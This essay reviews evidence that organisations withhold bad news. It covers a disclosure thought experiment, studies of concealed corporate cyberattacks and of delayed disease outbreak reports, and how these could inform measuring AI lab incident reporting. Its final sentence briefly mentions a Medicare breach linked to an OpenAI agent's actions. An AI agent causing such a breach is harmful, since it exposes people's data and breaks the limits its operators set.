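Senders can gain by withholding when receivers are not sceptical enough of silence, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a sender has a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and wants the receiver to guess high. A fully sceptical receiver would guess 1 when the sender stays silent. If receivers guess 2.5 instead, senders with a 1 or a 2 gain by staying silent. The hidden numbers then average 1.5, so the receivers' guesses are too high by 1 on average.

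Jin and colleagues' evidence that people withhold bad news when doing so benefits them is strong because every sender had the information and the researchers controlled the incentives. The feedback result also matters for AI forecasting because forecasters seldom learn what a silent lab withheld, so they have little chance to correct their assumptions.

The experiment does not show how often AI labs have bad news or how they weigh lawsuits or their reputations. Forecasters may also behave differently from laboratory subjects. Some who underestimated Cybench scores in 2025 made almost the opposite mistake by expecting labs to hide results that one lab later published.

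### Cyberattacks that companies kept quiet

Evidence from real companies is messier, but it involves real financial and legal stakes. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) examines attacks on US public companies between 2010 and 2015. It compares attacks the companies disclosed with attacks they kept quiet until outsiders found out. Because the data showed when each company first learned of an attack, the researchers could separate withholding from failure to notice.

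| Average fall in share value | Attack disclosed by the company | Attack withheld, then discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Within three days | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Within a month | 0.72% | 3.56% |

The monthly fall was about five times as large for withheld attacks as for disclosed ones. Amir and colleagues concluded that companies hide the more severe attacks. The companies' own damage estimates supported this, as did an index based on the kind of data stolen, the number of records and the source of the breach.

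Share prices alone would be weaker evidence, because investors may also punish a company for its secrecy. The index avoids that problem, but all three measures include only hidden attacks that outsiders eventually discovered. Suppose half of hidden attacks are severe, and outsiders discover 50% of the severe ones but only 5% of the minor ones. Then 91% of the discovered attacks will be severe, even if companies hide severe and minor attacks equally often. The study therefore shows that some companies withheld attacks, but it may exaggerate how severe the typical hidden attack is.

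Amir and colleagues also used the price differences to estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors see a 40% chance that one has happened. This figure depends on a model of how managers decide, so applying it to AI labs would be risky. The researchers suspect that lawsuits are the main reason for silence, since a lawsuit follows almost every disclosure. Companies with fewer analysts following them and weaker governance were also more likely to stay silent, which fits the idea that the chance of discovery matters.

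The number of hidden attacks is much less certain. Public companies disclosed about 300 attacks in the period, while Verizon counted more than 20,000 data breaches in the US private sector. Many of those breaches would have been at companies with no shareholders to inform or too small to matter to investors, so the ratio of the two counts doesn't measure the probability that a company discloses an attack.

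Share trading can provide further evidence of what managers knew. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading when companies withheld news of attacks. Managers were less likely to trade on an attack before disclosing it if state law clearly required a report. A pattern of well-timed sales suggests that managers knew about the attacks and expected the news to lower the share price, which a missing report alone can't show.

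Either method would be difficult to apply to AI incidents because both need companies with publicly traded shares and incidents serious enough to move the share price. Harm to one chatbot user may matter a great deal to that person's family but have no measurable effect on the value of a large technology company. The most useful part of the cyberattack data for AI researchers is the date each company learned of the attack.

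### Slow reports of disease outbreaks

Delays can also indicate reluctance to report. *Concealing Disease* (Worsnop, 2019) used data on how quickly countries reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 to test two explanations for late reporting. Governments may lack the laboratories and staff to detect an outbreak, or they may fear that other countries will restrict trade and travel. The paper found evidence that unwillingness, and not just inability, causes delays. Better surveillance alone may therefore not make reports much faster.

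Comparing official reports with informal ones can narrow down the cause of a delay. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* measured the gap between reports on ProMED-mail, an online service that shares outbreak news, and reports from the WHO. Once an outbreak is on ProMED-mail, someone has noticed it, so the remaining delay comes from checking, bureaucracy or reluctance. The gap was associated with countries' civil liberties and level of human development.

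This association could mean that less open governments withhold information, but it has other possible explanations. The researchers could not account for differences in communications infrastructure, and they used development data from a single year to explain delays over several years. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* is also hard to interpret, because a free press may pressure a government to report, but journalists and internet users may also help the government find the outbreak sooner.

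The SARS outbreak shows how much the choice of starting date matters when measuring a reporting delay. China reported the outbreak to the WHO 87 days after 16 November 2002, the date it later gave for the start. Nobody could have reported it on the first day, and readers can't tell from the total delay that Guangdong had already alerted Beijing in November.

Researchers could measure delays in AI incident reports in the same way, by comparing the first public post about a failure with the company's own report. This would work for chatbots and consumer products, but outsiders never see failures inside a lab, so measuring those delays would require internal records. In the Medicare case, only the 29 days between OpenAI documenting the breach and notifying Australia could reflect withholding, and some of that time may have gone into confirming what the agent had done.
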